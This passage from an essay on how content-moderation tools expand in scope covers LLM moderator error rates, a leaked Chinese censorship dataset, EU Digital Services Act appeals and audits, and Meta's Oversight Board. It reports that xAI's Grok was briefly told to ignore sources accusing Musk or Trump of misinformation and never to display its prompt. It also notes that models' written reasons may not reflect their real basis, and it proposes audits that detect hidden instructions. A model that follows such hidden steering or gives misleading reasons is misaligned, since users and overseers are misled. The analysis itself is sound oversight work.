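Suppose the operator adds a second category that is just as rare, and the model is just as accurate at detecting it. The model then makes nearly a million more mistakes, for a total of about two million. The share of correct flags stays at 9%, so a company watching only that percentage would not notice that anything had got worse. The second category may well be vaguer than the first. If the model wrongly flags 1% of other posts when it looks for "divisive" content, it adds almost 10 million false flags, and only about 1% of the flags in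 that category are right.

Reviewers can check flagged posts before they are removed. If they spend 30 seconds on each of the 1.1 million flags in the first example, they need about 9,200 hours, and the second category at least doubles that. An operator can pay for those hours, raise the threshold so that the model flags fewer posts, or delete flagged posts without review. Meta's estimate that about one in ten of its removals is a mistake suggests that a large platform can do much better than the example, by using stricter thresholds or more review. But skipping review is the easiest way to save money, and most of the resulting harm falls on users.

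The Bluesky study found the same effect in real data. Its researchers judged that 2.7% of randomly sampled posts broke the rules, a far higher share than in the example. Even so, when the four main models had the full rules, only 31% to 55% of their flags were correct. Bluesky's own system made no false flags in that sample but caught just 12% of the rule-breaking posts. The sample contained fewer than 30 such posts, so judging a few posts differently would noticeably change these percentages.

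### The leaked Chinese dataset

A database left on an unsecured server is evidence that a government wants to use language models for political censorship. It contained 133,000 examples for a language model that flags sensitive content, according to TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*. The examples included a complaint about rural poverty, a report about a corrupt Communist Party member and a plea for help from people whom police were extorting.

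The dataset also contained instructions for the model. AINews reports that they resembled ordinary prompts and gave "highest priority" to sensitive content about politics, social life or the military. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes 38 categories, including politics, culture and sports. A system with such broad categories may be meant to monitor public opinion as much as to delete posts.

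Nobody has publicly established who built the dataset or shown that a platform removed a post because of it. The dataset is therefore evidence that its makers intended to moderate content with a language model, and probably that they were able to, but it doesn't show that they deployed one. It is also weak evidence that language models remove the need for labelled examples, since its makers had collected 133,000 of them.

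Other sources do point to deployment, though of different technology. The Washington Times (2025) reported in February on leaked work logs from TopSec, a Chinese security company. Analysts at the American firm SentinelOne concluded that TopSec was probably helping with censorship by searching websites for sensitive words, and they linked the work to a project for the Ministry of Public Security. Word searches are a much older technology than language models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes AI tools doing the first scan in Chinese censorship while people make the final decisions, especially on ambiguous posts. Coded language and slang are still hard to understand without knowing the culture well.

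Chinese developers also train their chatbots to censor their own answers, according to Global Voices. Outsiders can test for this by asking Chinese and foreign models the same political questions and comparing how often each refuses. Consistent refusals would be evidence of censorship in a product people use, but not evidence that the model also removes other people's posts, which requires connecting it to a platform.

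China censored political speech long before it had language models, so this is not a case of counter-terrorism measures spreading to other speech. The new tools serve an existing purpose, as Russia's filtering equipment did. Language models may let censors cover subjects that used to take too much labour to monitor, such as local complaints about police or wages.

### The instruction to Grok

The evidence of deployment is much clearer for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025 users found a new line in its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation. The new instruction was to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

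Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He blamed an employee who had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He said that xAI had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved. No public evidence contradicts his account, but it is worrying because it means one employee could change what a chatbot told its users about two powerful men without anyone's approval.

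The instruction filtered the sources behind Grok's answers, and Grok deleted nobody's posts. The case therefore shows how easily an operator can steer a language model, rather than how one moderates a social network. But a moderation model takes its policy in much the same way, and an operator could similarly instruct it to treat accusations against the owner as misinformation. Such an instruction would fail both tests for creep, because it would have nothing to do with extremism and nobody would have announced it.

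The users caught the change because they could read the prompt. Babuschkin presented this access as company policy, but The Decoder (2025) reported that the prompt also included an instruction that Grok never display it. He said the instruction was meant to stop Grok from including the prompt in an answer by accident. People whose posts are removed by a moderation model usually cannot read its prompt. They see only that the post has gone, and even an employee may struggle to find out why. Palla and colleagues note that small edits to a prompt can shift the results and that companies may not record these edits. They suggest keeping a history of every change and the reason for it, as programmers do with code.

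That July, xAI changed Grok's instructions to make it assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). In that account, the company did not blame a rogue employee this time. Telling a chatbot to be sceptical of the press is easier to defend than telling it to protect two named men, but the change again took only a sentence.

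### The case for using language models

A language model may still be better for free speech than the systems it replaces, because it can use the whole post as context. A list of banned words can't distinguish a gun collector from an arms trafficker. In the Bluesky study, giving models detailed rules instead of category names roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and brought their decisions closer to human judgements. With the full rules, none of the four main models flagged any posts from verified news outlets, universities and other organisations. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, flagged 15% of those posts when it used its own fixed categories.

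The models still make mistakes about context. In Levi's study, several models classified a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer" under drugs, alcohol and tobacco, or treated adult content about "sex toys" as children's content because of the word "toys". The models also performed worse in languages other than English, which would matter a great deal to Syrians or Palestinians.

A prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the account's name, biography, stated country, number of followers and recent posts. With that information, a model might have recognised a Syrian human rights group and left its videos up. The same information would let an operator apply a stricter standard to people from one country, or to critics with a large following. An operator can't do this with a hash list, because it contains no information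 about who is posting.

Language models can also give reasons for their decisions. A trained classifier produces a score, while gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning, and a user who knows which rule the model applied can dispute the decision. But the written reasoning may not be the real basis for the decision. OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including statements that don't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) cites research that found models' explanations often lacked usefulness and trustworthiness. Paschalides and colleagues think a model's answers on separate criteria can help a reviewer, but companies shouldn't treat them as verified reasons for punishing a user.

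Appeals are the most promising use of language models. Many of the users in Human Rights Watch's study could not appeal, and review by people is expensive. At GPT-6 Sol's price, a second review of all 1.1 million flags in the example would cost about $1,300. If the second model dismissed 90% of the false flags and kept 95% of the correct ones, about 94,000 correct flags and 100,000 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct instead of 9%. People could then review only those posts, fewer than 200,000 in total.

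That result depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. Two models with similar training may both misread the same Arabic phrase, and the appeal would then uphold the error. An appeal also can't correct a bad rule. A model that correctly applied Meta's old ban on "shaheed" would have rejected appeals from people who had used the word to mourn a relative on Meta's list.

Because a policy written for a language model is easy to rewrite, an operator can narrow a rule as easily as widen it. With a language model, Meta could have put the Oversight Board's advice on "shaheed" into a prompt and tested it within days. But most of the four years Meta spent on that rule had little to do with software, because its staff couldn't agree on what should replace it.

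## Which forms of oversight have limited expansion

Meta's staff argued for years about the company's rule on the word "shaheed", and the company changed it only after asking an outside body for advice. Courts, appeals services, auditors, researchers and advisory committees also check what operators remove. To limit censorship creep, a check has to detect when an operator starts using a removal tool on something new and be able to stop the operator. Most current checks are better at correcting individual mistakes.

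### Citron's remedies

In 2018 Citron proposed clear definitions, accountability for government requests, detailed transparency reports and an ombudsman. She addressed these proposals to companies because she thought governments were unlikely to pass laws against censorship creep.

If companies published the definitions their moderators use, with examples, officials could see the limits before asking for a removal. GIFCT has done roughly this, so outsiders can trace how its criteria have grown. Meta publishes its policy on dangerous organisations but keeps the list of names private, so users can't tell when the list changes.

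To improve accountability, Citron wanted officials to identify themselves and submit removal requests through a separate channel. Moderators would presume that content should stay up and give reasons for granting a request, and a second reviewer would check each removal. The company would notify the user and allow an appeal. Meta did little of this when the Metropolitan Police complained about a drill track. An ordinary reviewer who later saw the clip found no violation, so a compulsory second review might well have kept it online. Citron concedes that extra review is expensive and hard to complete within a 24-hour deadline.

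She also wanted companies to publish the number, subject and result of government requests made under the companies' own rules. Twitter already did this for terrorism. In the second half of 2016 it received 716 government reports about 5,929 accounts and removed 85% of them. A similar report from Meta, broken down by subject, would have revealed the pattern of drill requests without anyone having to file a freedom of information request. Turner (2026) reports in Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company now notifies nearly all users whose posts it restricts under local law. But the British police and Israel's Cyber Unit usually ask Meta to apply its own rules, so most of the people they report don't benefit from this change.

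Citron's proposed ombudsman would have a background in journalism and would assess government requests and every addition to GIFCT's shared hash database. A small team could review the database's roughly 408,000 distinct items in a year or two, since at two minutes each they would take 13,600 hours, or about eight years of one person's work. GIFCT's published procedures include no such reviewer. Citron did not propose giving the ombudsman a veto, so a company could still have ignored the advice.

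Citron also considered separate rules for each region, so that European pressure would affect only European users, though she worried about dividing up the internet. Within Europe, platforms seldom vary enforcement by country. According to *Trading nuance for scale?*, which covers 439 million moderation decisions, platforms enforced the vast majority automatically and uniformly across the EU and its close neighbours.

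### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

Citron was too pessimistic about legislation. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), fully in force since February 2024, requires a platform to give users a "statement of reasons" when it restricts their posts or accounts. Online platforms must also send these statements to a public database, even if nobody complains. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms, including online shops, over six months. The most common reason was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which could cover almost any expansion in what platforms restrict.

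*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million statements that eight large social networks submitted for the second half of 2025. The statements contain only metadata, and outsiders cannot use them to find the posts they refer to. A researcher who noticed a jump in removals for violence could not tell whether the platform had removed threats or song lyrics.

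The data are also unreliable. X submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days and had a median delay of 31 days. YouTube's summary report lists about 30 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms, but only 170,000 appear in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation in their summaries but marked none of their statements as fully automated.

ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025) recommends separating illegal speech from speech that is harmful but legal, and requiring platforms to disclose whether they also applied a decision outside the EU. Both changes would help, but neither would show that a platform had started applying an old rule to a new target. To show that, each statement would have to identify the version of the rule that the platform applied.

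The DSA has forced some useful disclosures. Meta had refused to publish the accuracy of its classifiers in each language, but the Act requires such figures. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram now give them for all 24 official EU languages, which do not include Arabic or Hebrew.

Users can appeal moderation decisions to the platform. In the DSA's first two years they appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). No other check has restored nearly as much speech. The 30% is not an error rate for all moderation, because users choose which decisions to appeal. These appeals also can't do much about deliberate expansion, because the people who hear them work for the platform and apply its rules. In the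 first half of 2025, 99% of decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than acting on a report of illegal content.

People who want more content removed have also had trouble with internal complaints. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites tests by the campaign group HateAid. The group's success rate in complaints about negative decisions fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025.

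A user can then turn to a certified body outside the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, describes its process in its *Transparency Report* (2026). The user submits a form free of charge, and the centre asks the platform for the post. Its staff decide whether the platform followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If the platform does not send the post within 30 days, the centre can find for the user by default. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the centre's decision.

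The centre made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, taking 65 days on average.

| Result | Decisions |
|---|---|
| User won by default because the platform did not supply the content | 7,378 |
| Centre saw the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 |
| Centre saw the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |

The centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine, many of which concerned posts that users wanted removed. Where users wanted their own posts back, it overturned 52% of removals, including 22 of 36 under the platforms' rules on dangerous organisations and individuals. That sample is tiny and consists of people who felt wronged, but independent reviewers rarely see such removals. The centre also received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over account bans but could review fewer than 150. In 2025 YouTube objected that the centre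 lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. The company has since sent the centre its first cases.

Even when users win a dispute, platforms often don't act on the result. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report figures from User Rights, a German dispute body. TikTok handled content in line with the body's recommendation in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software, so they all have an interest in the system's growth, but that doesn't explain the gap between TikTok and Meta.

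Dispute bodies could detect an expansion if many people complained about the same new rule, but they would find it harder to object to the rule itself because they mainly check whether the platform applied its policy correctly. Appeals Centre Europe also excludes disputes about illegal content, so users cannot go there to contest removals under terrorism law.

### Risk audits and researchers' access

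Every year, the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to fundamental rights. They also pay for independent audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares reports on 21 platforms and two search engines.

A risk assessment would be an obvious place for a company to disclose a new use of a removal tool. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three years of assessments by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It found that many ran to more than 100 pages but described risks vaguely and offered little evidence, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026). The companies also paid less attention to fundamental rights than to other risks. Because companies write their own assessments, they may not list an expansion as a risk if they regard it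 as a safety improvement.

Researchers could learn more from platforms' internal data. Since October 2025, those at recognised institutions have been able to apply to a national regulator for data on systemic risks. The regulator checks their independence and data security, then sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to the request or for mediation. In Ireland, where many platforms are based, a platform may also be able to appeal under broadcasting law, according to Mondaq.

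Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). No researcher had yet obtained any data, according to an official in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). One team applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened and was rejected nearly four months later. The application failed on five of seven conditions, including proof of independence from commercial interests, according to DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). Vetting people who want private data is reasonable, but even if the process works, researchers will mostly study changes that took place a year or more earlier, and they can do no more than publish their findings.

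### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, chooses cases from users' appeals and from questions Meta refers to it. Meta must obey its ruling on a particular post but can reject its advice on the underlying policy. The Board can question Meta about its reasons, so it often learns more than an outside dispute body. It recently began reviewing account bans also.

The Meta Oversight Board's opinion on "shaheed" is the clearest case of an oversight body getting a removal rule narrowed. The board also restored the drill clip and revealed the scale of the police requests behind its removal. In January 2023 it ruled on an Iranian protest slogan, "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei"). Instagram posts containing the phrase then rose by 29%, according to Mr Branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). Some of that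 rise may have come from the protests. Few oversight bodies have tried to measure how much speech their decisions let through.

The Board's record on general policy is harder to judge. The Board reported in *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* that Meta had implemented, was implementing or claimed already to be doing 74% of 317 recommendations. This figure combines finished work with promised work. Meta's appendix on the second half of 2025 covers 89 recommendations, of which 21 were complete, 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term projects and two would receive no further updates.

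Meta can also act before the Board advises it. In September 2026 the Board urged Meta to keep professional fact-checkers alongside Community Notes, which let users add context to posts. Meta was already testing the notes as a possible replacement for fact-checkers in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

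The following month the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta for removing accounts belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the midterm elections. It also objected to restrictions on the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during the country's election. It said Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement worked during elections, which the Board had asked for after Brazil's 2022 election. The Board's rulings do little to help a campaign if its account is restored only after the vote.

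Meta created the Board and funds it. The Board still criticises Meta, but it is poorly placed to resist a change that Meta badly wants, because it relies on the company's money and voluntary cooperation. Platformer's *Oversight Board* reports that few people were satisfied with the Board after five years. The Board has no power over other companies, and an article in Just Security describes it as the only attempt so far at independent platform governance.

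### Human rights assessments and outside advice

In a human rights assessment, the company usually chooses the consultant, sets the scope and decides what to do about the findings, but the consultant may see internal data that campaigners can't get. BSR's review of Meta's Arabic and Hebrew moderation led to a Hebrew classifier and better routing of Arabic posts. Its assessment of GIFCT helped to justify a larger database.

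GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026) promises assessment tools for new and existing technical projects, and says GIFCT includes a human rights assessment whenever it activates its incident framework. GIFCT is also preparing a review of its work since BSR's 2021 assessment. These checks could detect expansion early because GIFCT's staff know what it is planning. But GIFCT runs the checks itself, and its former advisory committee could not overrule its board.

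The Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies, academics and human rights groups, discussed shared databases in October 2025. Participants warned of "scope creep" as companies move from sharing hashes to sharing links and usernames. The initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) lists blocking bulk downloads, automatically flagging unusual activity and requiring human review of high-risk entries among possible safeguards. Such meetings are useful for anticipating problems, but the companies that attend decide whether to act on them.

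### Courts

A court can order disclosure and bind an operator that refuses to cooperate, but only after someone brings a case. Claimants in Israel and the United States lost partly because they could not prove how official requests had led to particular removals. Courts can also be slow, as in the cases over Apple's removal of the immigration apps and Russia's blocking of opposition news sites. And judges enforce the law as it stands, which led a British judge to extend a filter for child abuse material to film piracy.

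### Controls on the tool itself

Some controls would limit a removal tool directly, without waiting for a complaint.

An independent audit of a hash list would let experts look at the files behind the entries. Citron recommended giving outside experts access to GIFCT's database, but no such audit has been published. The 2024 review led by START examined the database's criteria. If an auditor drew 1,000 of the 408,000 distinct items at random and judged 3% of them to be mistakes, the true share would probably be between about 2% and 4%, or roughly 8,000 to 17,000 wrong entries.

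A random sample is much worse at catching deliberate abuse. If someone had added ten political cartoons to the list, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 2.4% chance of including any of them. An auditor looking for expansion should therefore concentrate on recent additions and compare the companies that made them. The companies would also have to keep the original files, because an auditor cannot judge a picture from its hash.

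Another control is to require several independent bodies to approve an entry before it takes effect. Apple designed its scanner this way but never launched it. In GIFCT's database, one member can add a hash alone. Requiring a second member's approval would make it harder for a government to get a picture listed by pressuring a single company, but it would achieve little if both companies faced the same pressure or relied on the same list of banned groups. It would also delay new entries after an attack. To avoid that delay, GIFCT could let a single company's entry take effect at once but lapse after 48 hours unless another member confirmed it.

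A public log would record each change to a policy, with the old and new wording, the date, the reason and who requested it. GIFCT publishes some of this information for its criteria. Palla and colleagues have proposed version histories for moderation prompts, though a company could keep these private. A complete public log would have revealed the instruction to Grok about Musk and Trump, if xAI had recorded it honestly. An auditor would need to compare the log with the running system periodically, because an employee who makes an unauthorised change is unlikely to record it.

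Expiry dates are already in limited use. The English High Court planned them for orders blocking counterfeit sellers, and the EU's law on voluntary message scanning is temporary. The EU has extended that law, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a measure will end, but it does mean that those who want scanning to continue must win another vote. By contrast, a group banned in Britain has to apply to get the ban lifted.

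Finally, one organisation can choose the targets while another runs the system. Child protection bodies such as the IWF keep the lists that internet companies apply. The IWF has narrowed its remit twice, so separation seems to have kept its list from expanding. It did not prevent BT's filter from being put to wider use, because a court could order BT to apply a second list. Equipment that could block only one kind of target would be a stronger safeguard, but no company is known to have built such a filter. The body that chooses targets also has to have no stake in what is blocked, and the Premier League had one when it supplied addresses for British providers to block.

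### How the expansions came to light

The formal checks detected surprisingly few of the expansions.

| Expansion | How outsiders learned of it | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| BT's child abuse filter applied to piracy | A public court case | Legal costs, and conditions set by the judge |
| GIFCT's wider criteria | GIFCT published them | GIFCT's own definitions |
| Police requests about drill music | A freedom of information request | The Oversight Board, for one track |
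| Russia's blocking of opposition news | The sites became unavailable | Nothing in time |
| Pressure to remove apps that tracked immigration agents | Officials boasted about it | An injunction six months later |
| Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump | Users read the prompt | xAI withdrew it |

The DSA's database probably would not have exposed the police requests to remove drill music, even if it had existed and covered Britain, because 165 removals of one track would have been hard to find among hundreds of millions of statements. A published count of police requests by subject would have revealed them immediately. It would also have revealed Europol's move into migrant smuggling, which EU leaders had announced anyway. None of the voluntary checks could have stopped a Russian prosecutor, though an independent Russian court might have if the 2014 law had not let prosecutors order blocks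 without going to court.

Critics have their best opportunity to oppose an expansion when it is announced in advance, as with Apple's scanner. A rule requiring operators to publish each new category and answer objections before it takes effect would have delayed several of these expansions, though probably not those ordered by a court or parliament. The rule would need an exception for live attacks.

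### Secrecy, evasion and legitimacy

If a platform told a suspect straight away that the police had reported a post, the suspect might destroy evidence or warn others. That risk justifies delaying the notice in some cases, but not concealing how many requests the police make or what they concern. The Metropolitan Police released such figures for music, and nobody has pointed to an investigation that suffered. Judges and auditors with security clearance can examine sensitive files in private, as British judges did with some of the evidence on Palestine Action.

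Disclosure can also help people evade removal. Someone with a copy of a hash list could keep editing a propaganda video until it no longer matched, so the list should stay private. Publishing the removal criteria reveals much less, since Islamic State's supporters already know that platforms remove execution videos. Detailed rules, such as Meta's list of suspicious signals in posts about Antifa, are harder to judge. Publishing them could teach a militant which phrases to avoid, but ordinary users can't follow a rule they haven't seen. Publishing error rates and the number of names on a list would not help anyone evade removal.

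The objection about legitimacy is more troubling. An operator can point to its appeals process or advisory board when it wants to remove more, and reviewers who spend years improving a system may stop asking whether it should exist. BSR's work for GIFCT gives this objection some support. But one participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought that refusing to use shared databases probably carried larger human rights risks than using them, particularly for children and victims of violence. Abolishing the reviewers also wouldn't abolish the tools. It would be better to let reviewers recommend that the operator abandon a new use altogether, and to require the operator to publish their advice before going ahead.

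### When AI makes the decisions

The 3.8 billion statements in the EU's database average about 21 million a day, or nearly 250 a second. Platforms classified 43% of the decisions as fully automated, but the true share is probably higher because of how Facebook and Instagram fill in the form. In a full year, Appeals Centre Europe saw the content in fewer than 600 disputes over removed posts. Hiring more reviewers would not close the gap between that number and the number of decisions platforms make.

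Measuring the general error rate is still feasible. If about 10% of removals are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 removals will estimate the rate to within roughly two percentage points, whether the platform removed a million posts or a billion. But outsiders lack access to the posts, and the platforms' own figures are a poor substitute. Facebook reported to the EU that its automated moderation was 100% accurate after rounding, even though it found only 52% of the material it should have. Both figures can be true because nearly all posts break no rules, so a system that leaves most posts up is right about nearly all of them.

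A random sample could still miss a narrow instruction, just as it could miss ten cartoons on a hash list. An auditor could instead give the model pairs of posts that differ in one detail, such as whether an accusation is against the platform's owner or a rival. If the model removed far more of the accusations against the owner, the auditor would have good evidence of bias without reading the prompt. The tests would have to be secret and frequent, since an operator can change a prompt in seconds and change it back.

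Another AI model could check every decision, but someone would have to write its instructions too. Two members of Meta's Oversight Board argue in Tech Policy Press' *What AI companies can learn from the Oversight Board* that AI companies should accept independent bodies that rule on specific decisions and publish their reasons. Such a body could settle what a disputed rule means, and a company could then apply the ruling to millions of posts through a prompt. But reading one case at a time would not show the body that the rule had changed.

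People can still review changes to the policy a moderation model applies. A model may make 20 million decisions a day under a policy that its operator edits a few times a month. A small independent team could read every edit, test the model before and after, and ask who wanted the change. No platform is known to give outsiders that access.
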